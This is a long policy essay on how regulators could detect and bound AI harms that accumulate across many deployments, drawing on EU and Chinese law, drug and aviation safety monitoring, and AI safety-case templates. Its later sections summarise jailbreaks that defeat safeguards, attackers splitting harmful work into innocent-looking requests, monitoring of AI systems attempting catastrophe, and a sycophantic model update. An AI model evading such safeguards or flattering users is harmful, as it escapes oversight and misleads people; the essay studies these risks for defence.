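| Researchers' access | To the model, for testing | To the platform's data |

A platform has to assess its effects on elections and mental wellbeing every year, and independent auditors paid by the platform check its work. A model provider, however, can decide that such effects don't meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

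Article 40 lets researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. They apply to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A psychologist could use the procedure to request data about teenagers' use of TikTok, but it doesn't apply to a model provider's logs unless they belong to a designated service.

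Some chatbots already fall under the law because they are part of a designated platform. Grok is built into X, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it. Stand-alone chatbots are harder to classify. Legally, a platform spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't do. But ChatGPT can also search the web, and the law covers search engines whatever form their results take. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far more than the threshold. The Commission then said it was assessing whether to designate the service. A designation limited to search might not cover other conversations, such as a user talking to ChatGPT about loneliness, even though both happen in the same window.

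The Commission can also reach AI applications through the services that distribute them. In December 2026 it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that produce fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The regulator can question a single store about apps from hundreds of small developers instead of having to find each developer.

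### Objections to the AI Act's approach

The law's focus on capability may miss harm from less advanced models. An older model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants could reject the same people everywhere, and its provider might have no duty to look for the pattern. The Commission can designate a widely used model as posing systemic risk, which partly addresses this gap, but only if it knows how widely companies use the model. A broader definition, however, would impose costly assessments on many small developers whose models pose little risk.

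Providers also decide which risks to consider beyond the four specified ones, and where to set the limits. In early 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against a draft of the Code that made assessing many risks to democracy and fundamental rights voluntary. The final version requires providers to follow a process for identifying such risks, but providers still judge the result. Brando Benifei, one of those members, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that providers had also "obtained important concessions".

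Providers know their models best, and no official list could anticipate every harm. They also have to tell the AI Office how they identified risks, so an official can ask why a company with 800 million users left out mental health. These arguments are weaker on evidence, because a company that never analysed its conversations for signs of loneliness would have nothing damaging to disclose.

The Act also leaves a gap between its rules for models and its rules for applications. It calls a company that builds an application on someone else's model a downstream provider, and an organisation that uses a finished system a deployer. Both face their strictest duties only for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or, for AI inside regulated products, August 2028. The European Commission also planned to drop the harmonised plan for monitoring high-risk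 systems after release, to give businesses more flexibility. Records that each company designs for itself will be harder to combine, as with the derivatives reports.

A homework tutor is often not high-risk, and national authorities supervise most applications that don't come from the model's own provider. If a tutor in Ireland and a pharmacy chatbot in Germany share a fault, two authorities may each see half of the evidence. The AI Office supervises both the model and the application when one company makes both, as with ChatGPT and other leading chatbots. The Commission has also opened a channel through which downstream providers can report a model provider they think has broken the rules. Neither arrangement helps when downstream providers don't realise that anything is wrong.

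The hardest objection to answer is that the Act makes nobody responsible for adding up harm across providers. If five models each reached 40 million voters and won 40,000 votes for the same party, each provider might reasonably call its effect small, although together they would have won 200,000 votes. Some providers' safety frameworks make this worse with "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its precautions if competitors have already released potentially unsafe systems. CADE reports that at the July Taskforce meeting, the AI Office insisted that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

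The AI Office could add up the providers' risk estimates itself, since their incident reports, frameworks and Model Reports reach it through a single European Commission platform. The Scientific Panel can also alert it to a risk at EU level. But Samwald and colleagues allow providers to express their estimates as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid or a range of probabilities, and words such as "moderate" can't be added together. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the annual report required by the Digital Services Act, in which a board of national regulators and the Commission cover the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the designated platforms.

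## Could a regulator see the whole population of deployments?

A regulator that receives only the providers' own estimates has little to check them against. It could collect evidence itself through a registry of the applications in use, incident reports, or fleet data. Fleet data are continuous records from many deployments, including the great majority where nothing goes wrong.

| What the regulator holds | Population-level risk it can reveal | What it leaves out |
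|---|---|---|
| Registry | Correlated failure, if entries show which applications share a model | The harm itself, and usually the amount of use |
| Incident reports | Sudden or unusual harm, including a shared fault with visible effects | Harm that nobody notices or connects with AI |
| Fleet data | Accumulation, because the records give a rate; distributed misuse only if investigators can also link accounts | Use outside the programme, and outcomes that nobody records |

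### The EU's database

The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, the provider of the system must register it. The provider is usually the company that built the application, which may not have developed the model. Among the organisations that use the system, only public bodies must register. If 3,000 private employers buy the same CV-ranking tool, the database will contain one entry for the tool and nothing about the employers. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

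According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a full entry contains the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, its status, and the countries where it is available. The entry has no field for the underlying model or the number of users. A company might mention the model when it describes the system's components, but it doesn't have to, so two hiring tools that run on one model could look like unrelated products.

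The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, shortened some entries. A company that decides its hiring or education system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow task, still has to register it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Commission had proposed ending this duty. The final law kept the duty, but the company no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system.

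A regulator might never see the homework tutor and the pharmacy chatbot from the earlier examples, because many such applications fall outside the EU's high-risk categories. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules for hiring tools, which do count as high-risk.

### China's filings

China comes closer to having a record of which applications depend on which models. Companies must file a public generative AI service with the authorities if it could influence opinion or mobilise people. If the application simply calls a model that another company has already filed, the company instead registers it with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications at the end of October. Six months earlier there were 868 and 530, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*.

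According to Mondaq, registration focuses on who operates the application, which model it calls, what service it offers and how the operator handles safety. Live applications must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number. After a faulty model update, an official could look up the registered applications that use the model and contact their operators. The EU's database wouldn't allow this.

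The register is far from complete, though. Companies that use AI only internally are generally exempt. In April 2026 the regulator began an enforcement campaign that targeted failure to file or register, among other violations. In the first phase, it acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, about 15 times the number of applications on the register in October. Some of them had broken other rules, so the figure doesn't show how many were missing from the register.

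The totals also reveal little about scale. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that they are not counts of models or companies. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June, but the totals don't show how many used each service. The older rules on algorithms, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), require companies to report their field of application, type of algorithm and a self-assessment, among other things, but don't list the number of users.

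Entries probably don't keep up with model changes either. Providers often update their models, but in September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change to just one service's filing. An official who knew only a model's name couldn't have traced an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

In China, companies tell the regulator much more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the first public entries, on recommendation algorithms, contained almost no detail. In the non-public part of the filing, companies had to name their training data sets and upload a security self-assessment. For generative models, the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* lists a safety assessment, blocked keywords, test questions, and test accounts with and without extra content controls as filing materials.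 Companies that only register an application don't have to submit the safety assessment.

For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, who described repeated rounds of official testing before a model's release, mainly of its content controls. Such tests can find a fault before it spreads, but they can't show what happens when millions of people use the model. The public entries are still useful to outsiders. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined them into a single data set and noted that the United States has no comparable list.

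### How drug regulators find patterns in incident reports

A registry can identify who shares a model, but someone still has to notice a fault. Drug regulators look for faults in incident reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected reports of suspected side effects since 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The regulator often doesn't know how many people took a drug, so it can't calculate how often a side effect occurs.

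It can instead check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The same method would work for AI models. Suppose an authority has received 200 reports about model M and 4,000 about all other models.

| | Dangerous medical advice | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about model M | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Reports about other models | c = 200 | d = 3,800 | 4,000 |

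The proportional reporting ratio is

(a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (40 / 200) / (200 / 4,000) = 20% / 5% = 4

Dangerous medical advice makes up four times as large a share of the reports about M as of the reports about other models. If M's use doubled and nothing else changed, reports of every kind about M would double and the ratio would stay at 4. The ratio would also stay the same if people reported only one incident in 20, as long as they were equally likely to report every kind.

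Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed the method in 2001. They treated a drug and a side effect as a signal if there were at least three reports of the two together, the ratio was at least 2, and a statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. In their best-known example, 41 of 55 British reports about the antibiotic rifabutin concerned uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, compared with 754 of 592,712 reports about other drugs, which gave a ratio of 586.

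A signal is only a reason to investigate. Evans and colleagues screened 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further study.

### Where under-reporting misleads

A 2006 review of 37 studies found that the median under-reporting rate for drug side effects was 94%. Under-reporting distorts the ratio when its rate differs between kinds of incident. If newspapers covered a poisoning linked to M and reports of dangerous medical advice from M tripled to 120, the ratio would rise from 4 to 8.6, even though the model hadn't changed.

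The method can also miss real problems. If M were ten times as dangerous as other models in every respect, each kind of incident would make up its usual share of M's reports and every ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be 1 if all models gave the same dangerous medical advice. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a regulator could miss the most widespread faults.

Doctors' reports are also likely to miss a drug's harm when the condition it causes is common. Uveitis is rare enough that a doctor who sees it after prescribing rifabutin may suspect the drug. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common among the older people with arthritis who took it, so doctors had little reason to report them. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a clinical trial showed the danger, and researchers later estimated that it had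 caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Possible effects of an AI model, such as loneliness, rejected job applications and changed votes, are also common and have many other possible causes.

### Incident duties in the United States

California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that require incident reports, but neither is designed to find accumulated harm. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

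Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The 5,000 hospital admissions in the medicine example are 5,000 separate incidents, so the developer wouldn't have to report them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a deployer to report a pattern it notices in its own application.

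A Chinese guide from September 2025 does take totals into account. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that companies should alert the authorities immediately if they have five relatively serious incidents within 24 hours, or if one such incident affects more than 10,000 users. A large provider could easily reach these thresholds. But each deployer in the running example has exactly 10,000 users, so even a fault that affected all of a deployer's users would not exceed the second threshold.

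Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under this rule, called the Standing General Order, the company doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash, which removes one excuse for not reporting. The order originally required reports of the most serious crashes within a day, and a 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days.

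The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because companies don't have to include the distance their vehicles have driven. The agency's first data release listed 392 crashes that involved driver-assistance systems, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most competitors, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker that learned of crashes only from customers would report fewer, even if its cars were no safer.

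Companies also have an incentive to leave out damaging information. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Crashes can expose a shared fault quickly. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and the robotaxis' software misjudged how it would move. Waymo updated the software across its whole fleet. A dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves no comparable evidence, and nobody can identify which injuries happened within 30 seconds of a conversation.

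### What airlines learned from pooled flight data

Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. More than 40 airlines contribute, and they operate nearly all US commercial flights. ASIAS combines measurements that aircraft record automatically, such as speed and altitude, with pilots' voluntary reports and data on weather and air traffic.

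MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the analyses. In the original design, each airline kept its records on a server on its own premises. MITRE sent the same query to every server and combined the results, so the FAA could see industry totals. An airline could compare itself with the average without seeing any competitor's figures.

A board of FAA and industry representatives approves the studies. FAA rules forbid the agency from using data from an airline's approved flight-monitoring programme to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Congress has also exempted voluntarily shared safety data from freedom-of-information requests.

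An early study concerned cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground. One airline might have a few such warnings in one place and blame its own crews or false alarms. The pooled data showed clusters over high ground, including in northern California, where controllers were sending aircraft from many airlines along similar paths. The cause was in the airspace, which no airline controlled, and the FAA adjusted routes and altitudes.

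### How the FDA questions insurers' records

After the Vioxx case showed that incident reports can miss drug harms, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2007 to build a monitoring system covering 100 million patients by 2012. The FDA ran a pilot, then launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016.

Insurers and health systems hold the data, which include prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. Each converts a copy of its records into a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute sends the same program to all the organisations that hold relevant data. They run it on their own computers, check the output and normally return only counts. Patients' names stay with those organisations.

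One study in the pilot examined whether RotaTeq, a vaccine against a stomach virus, caused intussusception, a dangerous condition in which a baby's bowel folds into itself. The researchers analysed about 508,000 first doses in the records of three insurers and estimated that the vaccine caused 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). That is about eight cases in total, or two or three per insurer, too few for any one insurer to distinguish from cases that would have happened anyway. A smaller US study had found no increase. The FDA added the pilot study's finding to the vaccine's label in 2013.

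Unlike incident reports, the insurers' records include children who had the vaccine and stayed well, so the researchers could calculate a rate. They also didn't need a parent or doctor to suspect the vaccine.

### An equivalent for AI

An AI programme could send its queries in the same way. Deployers would keep their conversations, run a common classifier on them and return counts. It would need four things that aviation and medicine already have in some form:

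- A model identifier. Prescription drugs in the United States carry a National Drug Code. An AI provider could attach a code to every reply that identifies the exact version of the model, and the deployer would store it. The code would have to change with every update, since even an unchanged model can behave differently after its provider rewrites its standing instructions.
- A common unit of use. Airlines count flights, and drug researchers count doses or days of treatment. A count of medical conversations would suit the risk of bad advice about medicines, while hours per person would be more useful for loneliness.
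- An incident taxonomy. Drug regulators use MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that a doctor's "heart attack" and another's "myocardial infarction" count as the same event. For AI, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. A taxonomy for conversations would also need an option for "no incident", because models asked to find a problem tend to find one.
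- Protection for those who report. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to the space agency NASA, which can't punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI scheme could protect prompt, honest reports in the same way but punish concealment.

Suppose a provider moves half of the 5,000 deployers, chosen at random, to a new version of its model. Each deployer handles 10,000 conversations about medicines a year. The old version gives one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations and the new version gives 1.2. A typical deployer would see about one case a year with either version. If all the deployers reported their counts, the totals would be about 2,500 for the old version and 3,000 for the new one, a difference nearly seven times its standard error.

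Counts alone wouldn't stop misuse spread across many accounts, because investigators can trace it only by linking those accounts. Dangerous answers are also rare enough that the classifier's false alarms could outnumber them, so the programme would need people to check a sample of flagged conversations at each deployer.

### The burden on small firms

ASIAS and Sentinel rely on a few dozen large contributors that already kept the records for other reasons. Many AI deployers are small, and some store no conversations. If each of the 5,000 deployers spent 40 hours a year taking part, the total would be 200,000 hours.

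The programme could use a random sample instead. In the example above, about 430 deployers using each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would cut the total to about 34,000 hours. The sample would have to be larger if deployers differed a lot. Exempting every small firm would be simpler, but it would hide any harm that is more common where nobody has the time or expertise to check the model's answers.

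A registry has to list every application, because any it left out could be one that nobody can replace in an outage. But each entry could be short. The application's name, a contact address, the model identifier and a rough number of users would be enough to show which applications share a model.

### The risk of state surveillance

A government could use the same system to count conversations that criticise it. Officials would only have to change the classifier, and even from totals without names they could see which regions or age groups were becoming discontented. China already uses its filing system to control what chatbots say. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy but gave officials the knowledge to tighten the rules step by step.

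A law could limit an AI monitoring programme to named harms such as medical injuries, require an independent board to approve every query, and make the queries public. Deployers could refuse to run any query that returned individual conversations or counts for very small groups. These safeguards depend on courts and a press that can challenge the government. In a country without such courts and press, a registry of applications would be less dangerous than a system for querying their users' conversations.

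### Open-weight models

An AI programme would be least complete for models that anyone can download. China has tried to include some of them. According to Mondaq, a company that runs an open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public normally has to file the service itself if nobody has filed the model. This misses people who run the same model at home and criminals who don't file.

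Identifiers are also less reliable when models can be downloaded, because anyone can then retrain them. According to Mondaq, the Chinese rules don't specify exactly how much retraining turns a filed model into a new service. Two applications could use the same model name but behave very differently, or use different names but share a fault inherited from the same original model. An identifier would therefore have to record which model each version came from, and the version's developer would have to report that honestly.

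A Sentinel-style search of hospital data would include even patients who followed bad advice from a model running on a private laptop. But it could connect them to the model only if doctors asked them which model they had used and recorded the answer.

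## Can a safety case cover harms that emerge only across deployments?

A registry, incident reports and fleet data would give a regulator evidence, but someone would still have to argue from that evidence that the total harm is acceptable. Safety cases make such arguments explicit. In the running example, each of the 5,000 deployers wrote a sound safety case, but none covered the total harm. A safety case built differently might cover it.

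### How a safety argument fits together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its example from claims, arguments and evidence. The example starts with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Arguments break it down into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence, such as a test result, to support it directly.

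Safety cases rely mainly on two forms of argument. Decomposition splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with an easier one. For example, a developer can't safely let a model attack a real power grid, so it shows instead that the model fails practice hacking exercises. Each decomposition or substitution depends on a side-claim, such as that the list of parts is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

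A case for one pharmacy's chatbot might look like this:

- Claim: the chatbot's advice about medicines is safe enough for the pharmacy's customers.
- Argument: its answers to test questions are a fair substitute for its answers to customers.
- Evidence: pharmacists found no dangerous answer among 1,000 test questions.
- Defeater: customers often forget to mention other medicines they take, while the test questions list them all.

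### The step that fails

Suppose the top claim is instead that all deployments of the model together do not cause unacceptable harm. The obvious approach is to split it into 5,000 sub-claims, one per deployment, each supported by the deployer's own safety case. The split depends on two side-claims, that the list includes every deployment and that the total harm is acceptable whenever each deployment's harm is. A registry could support the first, but the second is false in general, and each kind of population-level harm is a defeater for it.

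| Harm | Why every part can pass while the total fails |
|---|---|
| Accumulation | One injury a year may be tolerable at one deployer, and 5,000 injuries a year may not be |
| Correlated failure | Each application can cope with a day's outage, but the public may not cope if they all fail on the same day |
| Distributed misuse | No single application contains anything that its own safety case counts as harm |

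In a footnote to one of their examples, Goemans and colleagues presume that individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. Their template treats this as a claim that needs its own support, and they expect developers to rely on outside assessments for it, including from governments. They consider the claim out of scope, so the template includes it without a supporting argument. They were dividing the total by type of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but dividing it by deployment requires the same claim.

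In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide everything a developer deploys into subsystems, such as a model and the program that monitors its output. They estimate the risk that each subsystem causes a catastrophe alone, then assess interactions between subsystems. For example, a jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards) could spread from one AI system to the next.

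They also reject the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for the chance that at least one of n subsystems causes a catastrophe, partly because developers learn from failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught by the developer, who then shuts everything down. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then at most 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, however many subsystems there are.

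Accumulated harm fits neither half of this analysis. No pharmacy chatbot causes a catastrophe alone, and the pharmacy chatbot and the homework tutor don't interact. There is also no failed attempt to detect, because each injury looks like bad luck. The missing step has to be supplied another way, and four ways seem plausible.

### Giving each deployment a share of the risk

Aircraft designers have long worked with risk budgets. The best-known figure is one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains its origin in its guidance for large aeroplanes. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by system failures. New designs were therefore to have no more than one accident caused by system failures per 10 million hours (10^-7). Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aeroplane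 has about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures, and dividing 10^-7 equally among them gives 10^-9 each.

An authority could do the same for AI. Suppose it would accept an average of 0.1 major events a year, or one a decade, across 10,000 deployments. Each deployment's share is 0.1 / 10,000, or 10^-5 a year. If every deployment stays within its share, the average total can't exceed 0.1 a year, even if the failures are connected, because averages add up. For harms that people can count, a safety case can use this budget instead of the false side-claim.

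A common cause can concentrate the same average number of major events into one rare accident. With independent failures, about one year in ten has a major event and about one in 200 has two or more. If the only cause is instead a fault in the model that strikes every deployment at the same time, once in 100,000 years, each deployment still has an annual risk of 10^-5 and the average is still 0.1 major events a year. But the fault would cause 10,000 major events together, and an authority willing to accept one accident a decade might well refuse that risk.

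A common cause can also push the total risk over budget. Suppose each of 10,000 deployers correctly estimates a 10^-5 annual risk of a major event from causes inside its own application. The model also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of developing a fault that would cause a major event at one deployment in ten. That adds 10^-4 to every deployment's annual risk and raises the average total from 0.1 to 1.1 events a year, eleven times the budget. Incident records would probably look consistent with the budget for centuries before the fault caused about 1,000 events in a single year.

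Aviation has separate rules for this. Designers must search for common causes, such as a fragment of a burst engine that cuts several hydraulic lines, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. An AI authority could reserve half the budget for shared components and make the model provider and cloud host responsible for it, which would leave each deployer 5 × 10^-6. A rule against single failures would make sense only for critical services, because an application with one model and no fallback could never meet it.

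Two further problems are harder to solve. Nobody can confirm such small risks from experience, because showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 10^-5 a year takes about 300,000 deployment-years without an event, or 30 years for all 10,000 deployments together. Aircraft designers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues doubt this is possible for modern AI. The shares also depend on the number of deployments. If there were 20,000, each share would halve, and deployers that had changed nothing would exceed theirs. Aviation avoids this by limiting accidents per flight hour, but the total number of accidents can then grow with traffic.

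A risk budget does not help with distributed misuse. When a fraud ring uses three applications for ordinary office work, none of the three has caused an event that anyone could count against its share of the budget.

### Arguing that the model can't do it

An inability argument claims that a model couldn't cause a harm even with all its safeguards removed. If the claim is true, it holds for 10,000 deployments as well as for one. Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer would support it with a red team, a group that looks for ways to make the system cause harm. The red team lists possible strategies for causing the harm and designs safe proxy tasks, such as basic questions about making a biological weapon. The developer then trains the model on examples of those tasks, to bring out any hidden abilities, and shows that it still fails them by a wide margin.

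An inability argument suits harms that take skill. Bad advice about medicines comes from a lack of skill, so a developer would have to show that the model never makes a serious mistake. A model that gives no dangerous answer to 3,000 test questions could still give one in every 1,000 conversations, which is 50,000 dangerous answers in 50 million conversations. The experiments with debaters and canvassers have already shown that models can persuade people politically, so a developer can't claim inability there. The argument also can't rule out a correlated failure, since any system can break.

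An argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability works better against distributed misuse, provided that the whole scheme requires that ability. The dating-app fraud needed no rare ability, so the argument would not cover it. A test of one system may also miss what many can do together. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as 10, 100 or 1,000 AI systems work on it jointly. Their test would still cover only one developer's systems, and a criminal can combine models from several companies.

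The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate it as strong for today's systems but expect AI that can do half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities. The argument matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

### Noticing and responding in time

When a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument, whose main claim is that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold T. The argument depends on estimating how much the assistant helps novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

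A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. It then calculates the expected harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards work by using up the attacker's time.

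Suppose 100 novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each has a 1% chance of success with no assistant and a 5% chance with an unprotected one, so the unprotected assistant would add four successes a year. If evading the safeguards takes 50 of the 100 days, each novice has the same chance as someone who spent 50 days with the unprotected assistant, say 2%. The uplift then falls to one extra success a year. The developer multiplies that by D and compares the result with T.

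The red team keeps working after release, and may buy jailbreaks on black markets. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, but novices need time to complete their attempts, so the risk takes three months to pass T and a response within one month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and their parameters highly uncertain, and they acknowledge that the method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm.

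This is already an argument about a population, because *a* counts attempts by everyone who uses the assistant. Of the four repairs, it suits misuse best, but it has gaps where the misuse is spread out. Someone who sends only innocent-looking requests spends no time evading safeguards, and the model assumes that attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. A developer could add such split-up requests to the red team's set, but the set would still leave out work that the attacker gives to another company's AI model. When the misuse comes through a deployer's application, banning the deployer also cuts off its innocent customers.

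The same reasoning applies to other harms if the developer asks how long it has before the harm becomes unacceptable. After a faulty update like OpenAI's sycophantic one, the developer may have no time unless it releases updates in stages.

Harms that accumulate are hard to notice in time. If the limit is 500 hospital admissions a year and a new version of the model causes them at a rate of 5,000 a year, it reaches the limit in about five weeks. A developer that takes a month to respond has less than a week to detect the problem. It might manage that by running classifiers on medical conversations every day, but not with a yearly survey of loneliness.

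### Writing a case for the whole population

The remaining repair is to stop splitting the claim by deployment and write a separate case about the total. Suppose people have 50 million conversations about medicines with a model each year. The top claim is that the model's advice leads to fewer than 500 hospital admissions. Four narrower claims support it:

- In the deployments that report to a shared monitoring programme, classifiers and human checks find dangerous answers in no more than one conversation in 10,000.
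- Deployments that don't report are not much worse.
- No more than one dangerous answer in 20 puts someone in hospital.
- Nobody can introduce a shared fault faster than the provider can detect and reverse it.

If the programme covers 30 million conversations and finds 3,000 dangerous answers, the limit of 500 admissions allows 10,000 dangerous answers in total, so the other 20 million conversations may contain up to 7,000. The case therefore fails if dangerous answers are more than 3.5 times as frequent in the unseen conversations as in those the programme covers. This defeater is exact enough for a reviewer to work with, and a random sample of the unseen deployments could test it.

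A population case needs a list of hazards that separate cases would miss. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists some, including failures that affect several high-stakes fields at once, bias that affects large groups in the same way, and damage to public trust. Assessing these hazards requires knowing more than that the deployments share a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether shared errors stay local depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards keep working.

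The provider is the natural author of such a safety case, because it can change the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes a process for assessing systemic risks from the company's released models. It uses the term for both catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. But a provider's case leaves out its competitors' models. A regulator could cover several providers, but it would rely on their data and would have to judge an argument it had written itself. A joint body, like the board that runs the airlines' pooled data, could see the total harm across providers but couldn't change a model, so it would make an odd duty holder.

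Each provider could write a safety case for its own model, with estimates in an agreed unit, and a joint body could write the case for the combined harm. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity within broad bands, such as powers of ten, when data are scarce. If five providers each reported between 100 and 1,000 admissions, the total would lie between 500 and 5,000. The joint body could then conclude that the total was above a limit of 400 and below a limit of 6,000, but it could not tell whether the total was above or below a limit of 2,000.

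| Repair | Accumulation | Correlated failure | Distributed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | Survives for countable harms, if someone pools the evidence | Fails unless shared components have their own share | Fails, because no deployment owns the harm |
| Inability | Fails for most, since they need no special skill | Fails | Survives only if the scheme needs an ability that no available model has |
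| Monitoring and response | Survives if someone can measure the harm quickly | Survives only with staged releases | Survives best within one provider |
| Case for the whole population | Survives where there is a common unit and enough coverage | Survives for known dependencies | Survives only if providers can link accounts with each other |

No row of the table holds in full, but the repairs can work together. A population case could set the limit, a budget could divide it between the provider and the deployers, and monitoring could show whether each stays within its share.

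### Setting the limit, and why persuasion resists it

Somebody has to defend the choice of 500 admissions as the limit. For sudden accidents, engineers often use an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. The permitted frequency falls as N rises because society reacts more strongly to one accident with 100 deaths than to 100 accidents with one death each.

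Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a single industrial activity to have more than a one in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances is one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, and the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it is 10^-9 a year for 1,000 deaths. Reducing the British figure in proportion to the number of deaths would give 10^-5 a year for 1,000 deaths. The illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, 10^-7 a year, is a hundred times looser than the Dutch figure and a hundred times stricter than the British one.

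These limits apply to one site, so they don't control the total either. If 10,000 Dutch sites were each exactly at the limit for ten deaths, there would be one such accident every ten years on average. An AI authority would have to set one curve for all deployments of a model together. That curve could cover a fault that shuts down many hospital systems at once, but like the limit from Buhl and colleagues, it would not cover 5,000 separate deaths from bad advice.

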